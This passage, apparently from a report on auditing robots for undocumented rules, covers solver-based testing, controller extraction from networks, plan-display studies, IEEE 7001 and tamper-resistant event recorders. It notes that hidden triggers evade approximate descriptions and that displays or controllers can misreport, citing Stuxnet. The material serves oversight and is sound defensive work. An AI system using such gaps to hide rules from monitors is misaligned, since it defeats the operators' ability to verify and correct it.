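With written code, the auditor can use the code itself to choose tests. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) describes a method that takes the branch conditions from the code, uses them to sort inputs into classes and selects at least one test from each class. The arm's three conditions are the button, the force limit and the job number, which create 2³ = 8 classes, so eight tests are enough to expose the hidden rule. As with the paths in symbolic execution, the number of classes can double with each condition, so a large program may have too many to test.

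A solver can search for any input on which the tree and the controller act differently. For the arm, it would return the job number 3,000,000,012. An auditor can therefore make good use of an incomplete tree by fitting it to the arm's ordinary behaviour, checking it against the manual and having the solver search for exceptions. Each exception reveals either an undocumented rule or a flaw in the tree, and nobody has to list safety properties first. Solvers and tree-building tools already exist, but combining them to search for hidden rules in robots is still a proposal.

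The solver can do this because every instruction in the code has an exact meaning. A network's arithmetic is equally exact, but solvers can handle it only for small networks. For larger ones, the auditor usually has to rely on a description that matches the network's behavior on most inputs, and a hidden trigger can be among the inputs where it doesn't.

An exact proof about a program extracted from a network does not by itself show that the network behaves the same way. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) distinguishes between matching results on samples, exact equivalence of the extracted controller, and transfer of that equivalence to the trained network. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to prove the controller's equivalence for inputs of any length, and checked the proofs themselves. Transfer to the network requires further assumptions, which experiments alone cannot establish, however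 many are run.

### Showing people the robot's plan

Many operators will never analyse code, but they could watch a screen that shows what the robot is trying to do. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested whether such a screen helps. The study used a small tracked robot that searched a pen for people. The robot had six goals, such as roaming, avoiding obstacles and sleeping to save its battery. A display highlighted each part of its plan as that part became active.

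Half of the participants saw the display, and half saw only the robot. They then answered questions such as what the robot was doing and why its lights flashed. A researcher who did not know which group each person belonged to marked the answers, with a maximum total of 6 points:

| Experiment | Participants | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute video online | 45 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
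| Live robot at a science centre | 55 | 1.89 | 3.52 |

The display clearly helped, but people who saw it still lost over 40 per cent of the points. One participant with a technical or scientific degree thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket.

The sleep goal is the closest thing in the experiment to an undisclosed stopping rule. Every so often, the robot shut down for a fixed time when it was near an obstacle. The display highlighted "Sleep" each time, yet only one of the 23 people who saw the display in the video gave sleep as the reason the robot stopped. The wording of the question partly explains this, because the robot also paused briefly to scan its surroundings. After the researchers reworded the question for the live experiment, six people answered it correctly.

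In follow-up work, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its plan aloud (*The Muttering Robot*), which improved understanding about as much as the screen had. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham developed a phone version of the display that shows the robot's goals and priorities in augmented reality.

These studies assume that the display is truthful. Wortham and colleagues treat people's understanding of a robot as separate from verifying its behaviour. Their display showed the steps that the robot's own planner reported over Wi-Fi. A rule outside the planner, such as one in the motor firmware, would not appear on it, and whoever writes the planner also decides what it reports. Engineers had the same problem with controllers infected by Stuxnet, which showed them a clean program when they read the code back.

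An operator can learn more from a display by comparing it with an independent measurement. If the arm's screen gives "force limit reached" as the reason for a stop while a separate gauge reads 10 newtons, below the limit, either the screen or the gauge is wrong, and the operator knows to check those two first.

### IEEE 7001 and event recorders

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets measurable, testable levels for how transparent an autonomous machine should be (IEEE, 2021). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) lists the five groups that the draft standard covered: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, the standard has five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent (IEEE, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*).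 Users need a simple way to understand what the machine is doing and why, while investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident.

An operator could specify a level in a purchase contract and have the robot tested against it. The levels for certifiers and investigators are probably more useful for finding hidden rules than the levels for users. But a robot could give a clear explanation for every documented action and still contain an undocumented rule that no test has triggered.

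Investigators also need records. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, to store sensor readings and relevant internal states. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system for sites where several autonomous systems work together. The investigator defines the bad outcome as a condition on the records, such as a robot coming closer to a person than the safety limit allows. AUDITA then collects the certified messages that led to the movements in question. It treats suspect or missing messages as explicit uncertainty instead of filling the gaps.

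For the arm, the operator could define the outcome as "speed is 0 while the button is released and the force is below 50 newtons". The records would then contain the job number that came just before the stop, as well as earlier jobs in which the arm kept moving. An analyst could compare the failing run with a successful one, as in Zeller's method. Recording four values of four bytes each 100 times a second would take up about 50 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary memory card.

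A certified message can still contain a false value, so the recorder should have its own connections to the force sensor, the button and the motor supply, and should receive the job number directly from the scheduling computer. If the recorder gets all four values from the controller, the operator only has a permanent copy of the values the controller reported.
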